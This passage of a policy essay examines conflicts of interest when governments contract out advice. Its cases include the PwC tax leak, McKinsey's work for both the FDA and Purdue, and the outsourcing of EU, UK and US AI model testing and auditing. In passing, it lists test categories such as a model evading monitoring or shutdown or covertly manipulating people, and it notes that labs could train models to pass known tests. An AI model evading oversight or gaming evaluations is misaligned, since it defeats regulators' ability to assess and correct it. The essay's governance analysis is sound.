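Most buyers seem happy with consultants. In the National Audit Office's survey of buyers, 86% called them valuable, including 40% who chose "extremely valuable", and only 4% said they were not valuable. The survey drew just 50 responses, from 13 departments and four other public bodies.

The survey also asked about consultants "in general", and respondents said they often used them for project delivery, digital transformation and change management. Its results are therefore little evidence of the quality of policy advice. Even a question about advice would have measured only opinion. Newfoundland's health department, for example, still defends its plan and might well have answered favourably.

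The Health and Safety Executive, then the parent body of Britain's Building Safety Regulator, praised the consultancy it hired to help set up the regulator. The firm's work included digital systems. The National Audit Office cites the launch as an example of consultants adding a lot of value.

The new regulator then struggled with one of its main tasks, approving the designs of high-rise buildings before construction starts. It is supposed to decide on most new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many applications took far longer, which delayed the construction of new homes. That June, five months before the audit office published the praise, ministers announced that they would move the regulator out of the Executive.

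The delays do not prove that the consultancy did a poor job. The regulator blamed developers' incomplete applications, while developers complained about unclear guidance and a shortage of qualified staff to review their designs. A firm can help set up an organisation and its software without supplying the engineers who will make its decisions for years afterwards. Judging the consultancy fairly would require working out how much of the delay came from the systems and procedures it helped design, and how much from a shortage of engineers that no launch team could have fixed.

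## What happens when a firm advises both the regulator and the regulated?

Even a careful firm may give bad advice if another client would benefit from it. Suppose a consultancy helps the AI Office decide how to test models and also helps a frontier lab write its safety reports. The consultancy could tell the lab which tests the Office plans to run, and the lab could train its model to pass them. It could also steer the Office towards rules that suit the lab. Even if it did neither, rival labs and the public would have reason to doubt the Office's decisions.

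Leaked information, biased advice and lost credibility differ in how easy they are to prove. A leak tends to leave emails behind. Biased advice is harder to prove, because an unbiased adviser might have recommended the same thing. A regulator can lose credibility without any proof of bias. There are documented cases of all three in tax, medicines and banking. These cases are fairly close analogies for AI, because the conflict comes from a firm's client list and not from the technology those clients make.

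### The PwC tax leak

In 2013 the Australian Treasury was preparing laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies and wanted to consult tax experts. Peter Collins, a partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement that December to take part. He attended confidential briefings and passed what he learned to colleagues in Australia and abroad, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), the first report of a parliamentary inquiry into consultants.

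PwC used the information to offer multinationals ways around the main new law, which took effect in January 2016. One effort, Project North America, earned the firm at least A$2.5 million. The committee estimated that A$180 million a year in tax was at risk, far more than PwC gained.

By April 2016 the tax office had noticed that companies were working to avoid the law. It demanded documents from the Big Four, but PwC held many back through thousands of legal privilege claims. By the end of 2017 tax officials had found hints that Collins had broken his promise. Secrecy rules stopped them from telling the Treasury exactly what worried them, and in February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

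The police looked at some of the documents that year but did not find enough evidence for a formal investigation. In 2020 the tax office referred the case to the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents. The Board cancelled Collins's registration and found that PwC lacked adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. It published its reasons in January 2023, almost seven years after the first warning signs.

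The leak then became a national scandal. According to the Australian Senate's *Government Senators' Additional Comments*, the head of the Board told a hearing in February 2023 that "20 or 30 people" at PwC had colluded. The Senate opened its inquiry in March, and in May another Senate committee published 144 pages of internal PwC emails. PwC's chief executive, Tom Seymour, who had called the affair a "perception issue", stepped down six days later. The Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation, and PwC apologised and stood down nine partners. It also gave senators the names of 63 people who had received at least one email containing the confidential information, but pointed out that receiving an email did not prove wrongdoing.

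Individuals have faced heavier penalties than the firm. The corporate regulator banned Collins from providing financial services for eight years, according to Capital Brief's *ASIC slaps ban on former PwC partner Peter-John Collins*. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025) cancelled Seymour's tax agent registration and barred him from reapplying for four years. AAP's *PwC censured, fined almost $100,000 after tax leak* reports the penalty a disciplinary tribunal imposed on PwC. The fine was about 4% of what the firm had earned from Project North America.

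In its final report of June 2024, the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee maintained that PwC had neither been completely open nor genuinely changed. The government was more forgiving. The Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025) reviewed the firm's governance and culture. By about the start of 2026, a department briefing recorded a decision to treat PwC like any other supplier, with progress reports every six months. Police investigations were still open, and the department said it would reconsider if they produced significant new information.

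### McKinsey's work for the FDA and Purdue

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and monitors their safety once they are on sale. McKinsey advised it for years while also advising Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time. McKinsey supplied staffing lists for only 37 of its 76 FDA contracts, but each of the 37 involved at least one consultant who also worked for Purdue.

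In 2011, the FDA hired McKinsey for about $1.8 million to help define the goals of the office that monitors drugs on the market. Four of the nine consultants were also working for Purdue. Two of them worked on projects to prepare Purdue for a meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children. McKinsey offered to supply "scripts" for that meeting. Another consultant on the FDA contract had been on a team that advised Purdue in 2009 to "defend against strict treatment by the FDA".

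McKinsey also used its government work to attract private clients. In January 2014 two partners emailed Purdue's new chief executive about the value of "who we know and what we know", and named the FDA as a client. A week later McKinsey began preparing Purdue for an FDA advisory committee on another opioid. The firm had already been pitching for that project, so the email may not be the reason it got the work.

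Information leaked within McKinsey too. In 2018 a senior FDA official sent a partner a document about proposals on opioids and asked him to share it with no more than three named colleagues. One of those three forwarded it to a consultant who worked for Purdue. The committee could not tell whether the document was shared further.

The best evidence of biased advice is a memo McKinsey wrote that January for Alex Azar, the incoming health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. Arnab Ghatak, a senior partner working for Purdue, commented on a draft. He told colleagues that he served an opioid manufacturer, then suggested that the government pay only for opioids in "abuse deterrent" forms, such as the newer version of OxyContin. McKinsey had earlier estimated that removing other generic versions from the market could bring Purdue and an affiliate up to $400 million a year. A colleague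 who served government clients objected to many of Ghatak's suggestions, but the memo's editor adopted some. The committee concluded that parts of the final memo appeared to favour McKinsey's opioid clients. It did not establish that the memo changed government policy.

Many of the FDA's contracts required McKinsey to disclose possible conflicts. The agency told senators that it knew of no disclosures under the ten contracts that specifically addressed conflicts, and that it learned about McKinsey's opioid clients from the media in early 2021. McKinsey responded that its proposals had frequently mentioned its pharmaceutical industry experience, but the committee found these mentions too vague to be useful. One consultant's 2019 biography described opioid work for an unnamed company but left out his many projects for Purdue.

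McKinsey also argued, in a statement reproduced in NCMA's *McKinsey & Company’s Alleged Conflicts of Interest*, that its FDA work covered "administrative and operational topics" and that it never advised on regulatory decisions or specific drugs. If so, its consultants did not help the FDA decide whether to approve OxyContin. But a safety office's priorities affect which drugs it examines closely. Operational advice can also influence policy. In an internal email, a McKinsey partner complained that a colleague had exaggerated what an FDA monitoring system could show about opioids, and that the claim had ended up in a speech by the agency's head.

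In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million, chiefly over its advice to Purdue on selling OxyContin, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*. The agreement also settled allegations that the firm had misled the FDA. While seeking a contract, McKinsey had told the agency that its consultants would not move to competitively sensitive projects for a significant period after working for the FDA. It then assigned them to Purdue projects at around the same time as their FDA work, and has admitted that it did not tell the agency. McKinsey (2024) said it had greatly improved its risk management and apologised for its work for Purdue, but the apology does not mention the FDA.

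### BlackRock and the limits of EU procurement law

In 2019 the European Commission invited bids for a study on building environmental, social and governance goals into EU banking rules. BlackRock Investment Management, part of the world's largest asset manager, won with a bid of €280,000 for a contract that the Commission had valued at €550,000. Complainants, including members of the European Parliament, argued that BlackRock managed large investments in banks and fossil fuel companies that the new rules could affect.

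The European Ombudsman (2020), who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, agreed that there were legitimate concerns. She thought BlackRock might have bid low because it wanted influence over the rules, or an inside view of how the Commission makes them, more than the fee. The Commission had asked whether the company received state aid, obeyed labour law and charged other public clients similar prices, but the answers would not have revealed why it bid so low. The Ombudsman accepted that any bidder may want to improve its reputation, but she considered a financial interest in the market under study a different kind of risk.

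Procurement law required the Commission to verify that the winner had no conflict that might harm its work. The Commission could exclude a bidder only if the conflict was real and not hypothetical, and the law's examples were narrow, such as an auditor checking accounts it had already certified. The Ombudsman argued that BlackRock's financial interest alone could create a real risk, and she found it "questionable" for the Commission to conclude that it had no grounds for exclusion. The Commission could also have cancelled the tender at any time before signing the contract in March 2020, without compensating the bidders.

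The Ombudsman made no finding of maladministration, because she thought the rules were too vague to help officials with such a case. She suggested clearer guidelines and asked the Commission to consider changing the law. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that Green members of the Parliament called for the contract to end at once. Marsh and Gillespie (2020) noted in *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor* that the decision gave the Ombudsman no legal power to force the Commission to end it.

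The Ombudsman ruled almost nine months into a 12-month contract. She was concerned partly about public trust, because the study was meant to inform policy in the interests of the whole EU and people had to be able to accept its results as legitimate. She did not find that BlackRock had slanted its work. The Commission could have avoided doubts about the study's legitimacy fairly easily, since it had eight other bids.

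A July 2026 complaint by five campaign groups raises similar questions about Guidehouse, whose European arm also won the UK Cabinet Office contract for "AI-led" services. *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that from October 2024 to July 2025, Guidehouse worked on a study for the Commission about designing an auction for imported renewable hydrogen. Research cited in the complaint found that from January 2024 until at least October 2025, the firm also worked with H2eart for Europe, an alliance of gas storage operators and fossil fuel companies that promotes underground hydrogen storage. If those dates are right, Guidehouse was working with the alliance throughout the Commission's study.

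The groups want to know how the Commission checked for conflicts, and they have asked it to review all its contracts with Guidehouse. They describe a potential conflict but do not identify any biased advice in the study. The auction concerned imports, so the connection with storage is also less direct than the one between McKinsey's work on drug safety and OxyContin.

### Is experience on both sides useful?

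Consultancies argue that they give governments better advice because they know how companies work. PwC told the Senate's 2015 inquiry into tax avoidance that it regularly worked with lawmakers to help improve tax law. The argument has some merit, because an official who has never worked at a multinational may write a rule that its accountants can quickly avoid. The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission relies partly on expertise from the industries it regulates.

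McKinsey made the same argument to opioid makers, saying in a 2009 draft presentation that working for regulators had given it "insights into the perspectives of the regulators themselves". Experience on both sides therefore helps both kinds of client, but a company may gain more from knowing a regulator's plans than the regulator gains from general knowledge of the industry.

Governments can get much of this knowledge without hiring a firm that currently serves the industry, either by employing people who used to work in it or by inviting companies to comment publicly on a draft. Officials who read a public comment know whose interests it represents and can compare it with others. The BlackRock complainants similarly distinguished one contribution to a consultation from a contract to write the study. For AI, though, the best experts may have left a lab only months ago or still hold shares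 in one, and many consultancies have commercial alliances with AI labs.

### Which safeguards would have worked?

The table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have stopped the conflict if the government had enforced it. The Guidehouse column assumes the complaint is accurate.

| Safeguard | PwC | McKinsey | BlackRock | Guidehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing other clients | No | Probably | No | Possibly |
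| Information barrier inside the firm | Only if Collins did no client work | In part | No | No |
| Exclusion from bidding | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling-off period for staff | No | In part | No | Only if it covered the whole firm |
| Complete separation of the businesses | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Disclosure helps when the client does not know about the conflict and would act on it. The FDA might have refused to share consultants with Purdue if McKinsey had disclosed the overlap. Disclosure would have added little for the Treasury, which already knew that PwC advised multinationals, or for the Commission, which already understood BlackRock's business.

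Disclosure also depends on the firm's honesty. McKinsey repeatedly certified that it had no relevant conflicts, and the FDA relied on its contractors to report them. An AI regulator could check such statements by requiring every lab to list its consultants and comparing those lists with its own list of consultants. In Australia, the PwC affair led to stricter breach-reporting rules for tax agents (Partis, 2025, *TPB terminates former PwC CEO's tax agent status following tax leaks failures*). Prompt reporting might have exposed Collins years earlier, but it would not have prevented the first leak.

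An information barrier keeps the team that advises the government from sharing files with the rest of the firm. It cannot work if one person belongs to both sides. Collins led PwC's international tax practice while he advised the Treasury, and several McKinsey partners served the FDA and Purdue at the same time. The Commission counted the barrier as a strength of BlackRock's bid. The Ombudsman replied that the barrier would not make the project team forget the company's interests, and that staff might later move from one side to the other. In a separate contract with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, BlackRock acknowledged that some senior executives might "sit atop" its barrier, with access to information from both sides.

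KPMG Australia staff passed sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus to colleagues bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). A month later, KPMG stopped taking new state government work after more revelations about confidential client information, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner* (2026). These events are another reason for caution, but we can't infer how often information barriers work from only the failures that came to light.

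Excluding conflicted firms from bidding would have been the simplest solution in the BlackRock case, and in the McKinsey case if the FDA had known the facts. It probably would not have covered Collins, because he took part in confidential consultations and an advisory group rather than a tender. Governments can also use exclusion as a punishment. The Nightly's *PwC tax leaks saga* reports that Senator Barbara Pocock wanted to bar PwC from government work for five years, which the government has not done. Exclusion leaves fewer suppliers to choose from. The Commission had nine bidders and could manage without one, but a regulator that needs a rare kind of AI evaluation may have only two or three.

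A cooling-off period stops consultants from moving straight from a regulator to the companies it oversees. McKinsey promised one and then ignored it. If the FDA had checked the staffing, the promise would have prevented some of the overlap, but it would not have affected Ghatak, who never worked directly for the agency. A cooling-off period would not have stopped Collins either, because he shared the Treasury's plans while he was still advising it. The right length for the period depends on how long the information stays valuable. If an AI regulator replaces its tests every six months, a consultant's knowledge of the old ones may soon lose most of its value, but knowledge of how the regulator's officials think will last longer.

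Structural separation puts the government work into a different business. PwC first proposed to "ringfence" its federal work under a separate board while keeping ownership. It then agreed in 2023 to sell its government business to an investment firm, Allegro Funds, for A$1. A sale is safer than ringfencing because the advisers no longer have colleagues who profit from tax avoidance. An adviser could still leak to outsiders, and the government would have to check what else the new owner invests in. The separate firm may also know less about the industry, as the consultancies' argument implies.

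Exclusion from bidding is the only one of these safeguards that can also serve as a penalty, and it falls on the firm, not on the individual consultants. The Tax Practitioners Board could punish Collins and Seymour because tax agents have to register, but consultants in most fields do not have to. The University of Bristol briefing recommends independent licensing for consultants and published declarations of their conflicts of interest. A licence would have given American officials another way to discipline McKinsey's partners, possibly well before the 2024 settlement, but it would have made no difference to BlackRock, which did not break any rule.

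## Which AI governance work do governments contract out?

AI regulators could easily face the kind of conflict of interest the FDA had with McKinsey, because governments have already hired firms and non-profits that also work with AI companies. These suppliers help run consultations, build tests for models, review officials' methods and pay report authors.

Governments also buy AI systems. For example, the European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* is a tender for chatbots that the public can use, and Contracts Finder (2025), a British register, lists a £1.5 million contract for "AI Proof of Concept Services". A chatbot may save officials time, but it won't help them decide whether a lab's safety report is good enough. Counting every public contract that mentions AI would therefore exaggerate how much AI governance the state has outsourced.

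### Who helped with the EU's Code of Practice

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. About 1,000 people took part in the meetings and workshops, so the experts needed a lot of practical help. The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to provide it. Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, says it also helped the Office prepare the Code.

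The Commission ordered the support work under a 2022 framework contract, which lets it buy from suppliers it has already selected. Insiders described the work in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They said the consultants dealt with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Wavestone would not confirm what it did, citing its customers' privacy.

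Most of this work is administrative, and the state loses little expertise by contracting out tasks such as booking speakers. Summarising comments is more sensitive, because a busy drafter may read only the summary. Officials could also learn a good deal from doing it themselves, since companies and campaign groups use the comments to explain what they object to and why.

The campaign groups found that all three contractors had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone had been introducing Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies since 2023. It won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already supporting the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay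 CEPS €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. As Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, and that the Commission should reject any consultancy with such an interest. The Commission's tender had ruled out bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work. The groups also relied on the Ombudsman's 2020 decision about BlackRock, although it had found the conflict rules too vague to help officials.

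The consultants do have ties to technology companies, but it is less clear whether those ties amount to a conflict of interest under EU rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policy for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that such ties do not automatically create a conflict. He thought these ones could still compromise the consultants, and he wanted to know whether the firms had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Neither the firms nor the Commission has answered publicly.

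It is also unclear which way the ties would push a consultancy. Wavestone might want a weak Code, because strict rules could make Copilot slower or more expensive to introduce in Europe. But it also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules increase demand for that advice. CEPS's position is simpler, since some of its members would have to follow the Code and could stop paying their fees if they disliked CEPS's work.

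According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said they had sent the Commission questions before complaining and had received no answer. The Commission did respond to a separate accusation that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than everyone else. It said all participants had the same opportunities to engage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That reply does not address the consultants' commercial ties.

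The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint or announced an inquiry into it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) closed a separate inquiry about the energy that general-purpose AI models use. In an earlier case about a consultancy that the Commission had hired to study merger policy, the European Ombudsman (2023) closed its inquiry less than five months after opening it and concluded that no further inquiries were justified. A ruling on the Code contract would now come too late to affect the drafting.

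Concerns about conflicts of interest also arise when governments use individuals instead of firms. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* is about an adviser the Commission appointed directly. Campaigners object to his board positions and his shares in AI companies.

### Did the consultants change the Code?

A conflict of interest can exist without affecting the work. To show that this one did, the groups would need to identify a passage in the Code that changed because of the consultants' actions. They found passages that changed in the companies' favour, but their evidence suggests that direct lobbying caused those changes.

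Google and Microsoft, for example, both asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that every provider must check to a list of optional ones. They used identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments. The drafters made the change in the third draft. They also weakened the copyright rules in that draft, so that a provider no longer had to investigate datasets it obtained from others and only had to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about them.

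The companies did not need a consultant to make these arguments. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while about 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an online platform and vote for the ones they wanted answered. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Even the link between the lobbying and the third draft is only a reasonable inference, because the experts might have had their own reasons for the changes.

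The consultants could have influenced the text through their summaries. A researcher could check this by comparing the summaries with the original comments. If the consultants regularly left out campaigners' objections but kept companies' objections, that would be good evidence of bias. Until someone does this comparison, the case supports only criticism of how the Commission chose its suppliers and how little it disclosed about them.

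### Six contracts for assessing models

The AI Office has since bought help that is much more directly related to its decisions about individual models. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission sought contractors to help the Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and assess the risks their models pose. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, each with its own contract. Five lots each cover a type of risk, and the sixth covers the software for running tests. The examples in this table are illustrative.

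| Lot | Subject | Example of what a test might examine | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Whether a model helps a novice do dangerous laboratory work | FAR.AI leads |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Whether it can break into a protected network | Not identified |
| 3 | Loss of control | Whether it avoids monitoring or shutdown | Not identified |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Whether it can covertly change people's behaviour | FAR.AI is a subcontractor; lead not identified |
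| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Whether it treats some groups unfairly when many organisations use it | Technopolis Group, with partners |
| 6 | Interface for testing AI agents | How well it completes long tasks with software tools | Not identified |

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit founded in 2022, describes the first lot in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk models. Three subcontractors add expertise in modelling threats, chemical and nuclear weapons, and building tests. Technopolis has brought in the research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, two other firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The Technopolis project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

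None of the named suppliers belongs to the Big Four. Governments still use general consultancies to organise AI rulemaking, but the Commission has mainly used small specialist organisations to test for dangerous AI abilities. Warnings about large consultancies that sell a client one project after another may apply less to these suppliers. Technopolis is a partial exception, because it presents its new contract as building on its earlier work on the Code. This could provide useful continuity or begin a long dependence on one firm.

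The budget averages about €3 million a year over three years, or roughly €500,000 a year for each lot, which would pay for only a handful of specialists. The Commission could probably have afforded to hire that many people itself, but finding them would have been harder. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that regulators are losing technical experts to technology companies that pay better. The Office also had little time, since its enforcement powers took effect six months after FAR.AI announced its contract.

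### Why the Commission wants secret tests

In each of the five risk lots, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model might cause harm and set thresholds for concern. They then adapt existing public tests, build new ones that are "private to the Commission", and write a standard procedure and a template for reporting the results. They also brief officials regularly on new developments. On request, they run more complex studies, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

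The private tests matter because a lab could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a published biology test without making it refuse similar requests that the test left out. The lab might do this by accident if published questions ended up in its training data. Officials with unpublished questions can check whether a model that does well on the lab's own tests also does well on theirs.

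However, the contractors who write private tests know what is in them, and some also work for the labs. SecureBio licensed its tests to several frontier labs and assessed models for them before release, according to *2025 in Review*, by its leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026). It also gave labs training data and lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their own data, and the labs used these in building several models.

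SecureBio could therefore have a conflict of interest in two ways. Its staff could use what they know about the Commission's tests in a project for a lab, even unintentionally. And if the Commission asked SecureBio to test a model that a lab had built with SecureBio's filtering lists, SecureBio would be checking whether its own work had succeeded, and a poor result would embarrass both it and the lab.

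Nothing suggests that SecureBio has leaked a test or softened a result. It published this account of its work for the labs, whereas the FDA learned about McKinsey's opioid clients from the media. The Commission can therefore plan for the overlap, for example by having another consortium member test any model that SecureBio helped to build, and by withholding some test questions from anyone who works on lab projects. It would lose more by excluding SecureBio altogether, because few organisations have comparable experience and part of SecureBio's skill comes from working with the labs.

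### Will the Office own an asset in 2029?

When the contracts end, the Commission should have a collection of tests, a written procedure for using them and the software to run them. If its own staff could not operate and update these, the Commission would have to hire the contractors again or let the tests go out of date.

According to SecureBio (2026), part of its job is to fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system. Labs already use SecureBio's tests, so running them again lets officials check a lab's figures but is unlikely to catch a lab that has prepared for them. SecureBio will also build custom tests for threats that existing tests miss, and measure how human experts perform so that officials can interpret a model's score. The custom tests are more valuable to a regulator, but they will lose value as models improve, because a test that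 every new model passes easily is little help in identifying the more dangerous ones.

Officials can learn from the workshops because they take part in them, but they will probably learn less from a finished uplift study or a briefing on the latest research. The public tender notice specifies who may see the new tests but not whether officials must learn to change them. The Office could check whether its staff can do the work themselves by asking them to run a complete evaluation without help in 2027 and comparing their results with the contractors'. That would leave more than a year to fix any problems before Technopolis's project ends.

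The AI Office already has people who understand the subject. Its staff and those of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, helped write an article on how much testing regulators should demand, according to the Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). Their expertise makes officials more likely to notice poor work. But knowing how much testing to demand is different from being able to do the testing, and three years is a long time for the Office to leave that work to others.

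### What Britain buys

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests frontier models. It bought research and testing on cyberattacks and on models' ability to act autonomously from the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the contract's total value as £5 million, more than half of the AI Office's budget for all six lots. The notice also gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, without explaining the difference.

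Eighteen suppliers bid for that contract, thirteen of them small or medium-sized businesses, and quality counted for 70% of the score. The Institute apparently had a real choice, which weakens the claim that governments must accept whatever evaluator is available. But the notice does not show how many of the eighteen could have done the work well.

The Institute also paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review its methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single bid and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the grounds for not inviting others. Reviewing methods is a good use of an outsider, because the people who designed a method tend to overlook its weaknesses. The Institute would need to judge SaferAI's criticisms, and it was probably well placed to do so because it had developed the methods itself.

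Under a third British contract, Mila, the Quebec AI institute, received £720,000 to help produce the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) describes work closer to staffing than to research. The department needed an organisation to find, hire and pay the specialists who would write the report, as well as the designers and proofreaders.

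DSIT did not hold a competition, because ministers had already appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and Mila's founder, to chair the report. He decided its final scope, chose its writers and managed the drafting, while the Institute provided the secretariat. DSIT argued that the writers had to answer to him, and that only a contract with his organisation could ensure this. Because this argument depended on who the chair was, his appointment also settled who would get the money. The department did prepare a conflict of interest assessment.

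This contract probably did little harm to the state's expertise. Much of the report's value depends on outsiders writing it, because readers in other countries might distrust a report by British civil servants. Officials could still learn from the process through the secretariat. According to DSIT's award notice, the contract was due to end in March 2026, and Britain would then have had to buy similar help for another edition.

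### What the United States buys

The American body that tests frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can make voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it leads its own evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

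The US government has also turned to outside suppliers for work on biology and chemistry. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* set out a plan to sign one-year agreements with several organisations, with up to four one-year extensions. Each agreement sets the terms for later orders but does not oblige the government to spend the full amount. SecureBio signed one in August 2025 with a ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists a single order under it, worth $331,800. Adding up the ceilings would therefore greatly overstate what the government had spent.

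Signature Science (2025), a consulting firm that serves both government and industry, announced a second agreement, also with a $3 million ceiling. It offers red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies. Having two suppliers gives the centre an alternative if one does poor work or has a conflict of interest over a particular model, though this is less useful if both firms advise the same lab.

The centre also uses its own staff. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST has also advertised for a specialist to design and run evaluations of biological AI models, using a fast hiring procedure for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates". This combination of staff who test models and contractors who supply rarer skills is close to what an intelligent client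 needs. The shortage of candidates suggests that the government could not easily replace its contractors with employees.

Some suppliers work for several governments. SecureBio builds biological tests for both the United States and the EU, and SaferAI reviewed Britain's methods before joining the EU consortium. Each government benefits from what the supplier learned with the others. But if SecureBio's tests missed a dangerous ability, officials in Washington and Brussels might miss it too, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

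### Which decisions stayed with officials

Governments have kept the formal decisions in all of these contracts. Outsiders have more influence over the material on which officials base those decisions.

| Work | What outsiders decide or shape | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The wording, and the summaries of comments | Whether to approve it, together with member states |
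| AI Office tender | Risk scenarios, thresholds and tests, some of them jointly with officials | Whether to demand changes or restrict a model |
| Rethink Priorities' UK contract | Research and test results | How to respond to the risks |
| SaferAI's UK review | The verdict on the Institute's methods | Whether to change the methods |
| International AI Safety Report | Its scope, authors and content | Who chairs it |
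| US biology and chemistry tests | The design of tests | Which models to examine and what to conclude |

The thresholds in the AI Office's tender deserve the most attention, because setting them comes close to making the regulatory decision. Suppose a workshop sets the threshold for concern at the point where novices complete twice as many steps of a dangerous procedure with a model's help as without it. Most of the judgement goes into that choice, so the Office will later find it hard to ignore a study in which novices complete two and a half times as many steps, or to act on one in which they complete one and a half times as many.

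Contractors can calculate how much a model helps, but officials have to decide how much help is too much. Even experts are unsure how to link the two, and Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how far performance on their tests reflects real-world danger. A lab that disagrees with a threshold will ask the Commission to justify it. Officials who debated the number in the workshop should be able to do so, but those who only approved the minutes would have to ask the contractor.

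## Can paid private auditors be trusted to check AI companies?

A government can also leave the checking to auditors hired by the AI companies and have officials read their reports. This costs taxpayers little and lets a small office cover many companies, but it makes the audited company the auditor's client. McKinsey had divided loyalties because both the FDA and opioid makers were paying it, whereas an auditor hired by an AI company may be paid only by that company.

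### How an audit market works

Suppose a frontier lab can choose between two auditors, one known for finding problems and the other for finishing quickly with a clean report. A lab that only wants to meet a legal requirement will prefer the second, so the first will lose business unless it becomes more lenient, even if nobody lies. But a lab that wants to reassure hospitals or insurers may choose the stricter auditor because they value its approval more. Competition therefore improves audits only if the people who rely on them can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. This is difficult because an audit, like most consultancy, is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after it is delivered.

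An auditor's incentives depend largely on who chooses it, who pays it, who sees its report and who can punish it for a bad one. The table compares two versions of a pollution audit in India with two audits that technology laws require.

| Audit system | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? | Who can punish a bad audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, before reform | The factory | The factory | The factory and the regulator | The regulator, by decertifying the auditor |
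| Gujarat, in the experiment | Chance | A central fund | The factory and the regulator | The regulator; inaccurate auditors also earned less in the second year |
| New York City's hiring law | The employer or its software vendor | The employer or vendor | The public sees a summary | The city can fine the employer, but nobody licenses the auditors |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The European Commission, and the public with some redactions | The Commission can fine the platform, but nobody licenses the auditors |

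An auditor that hopes to sell other services to the same client has a further reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients that had shown interest in buying other services later. The evidence is mixed. Another study the paper cites found no such effect on independent experts' reports for companies facing takeovers. The paper concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors.

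### The Gujarat experiment

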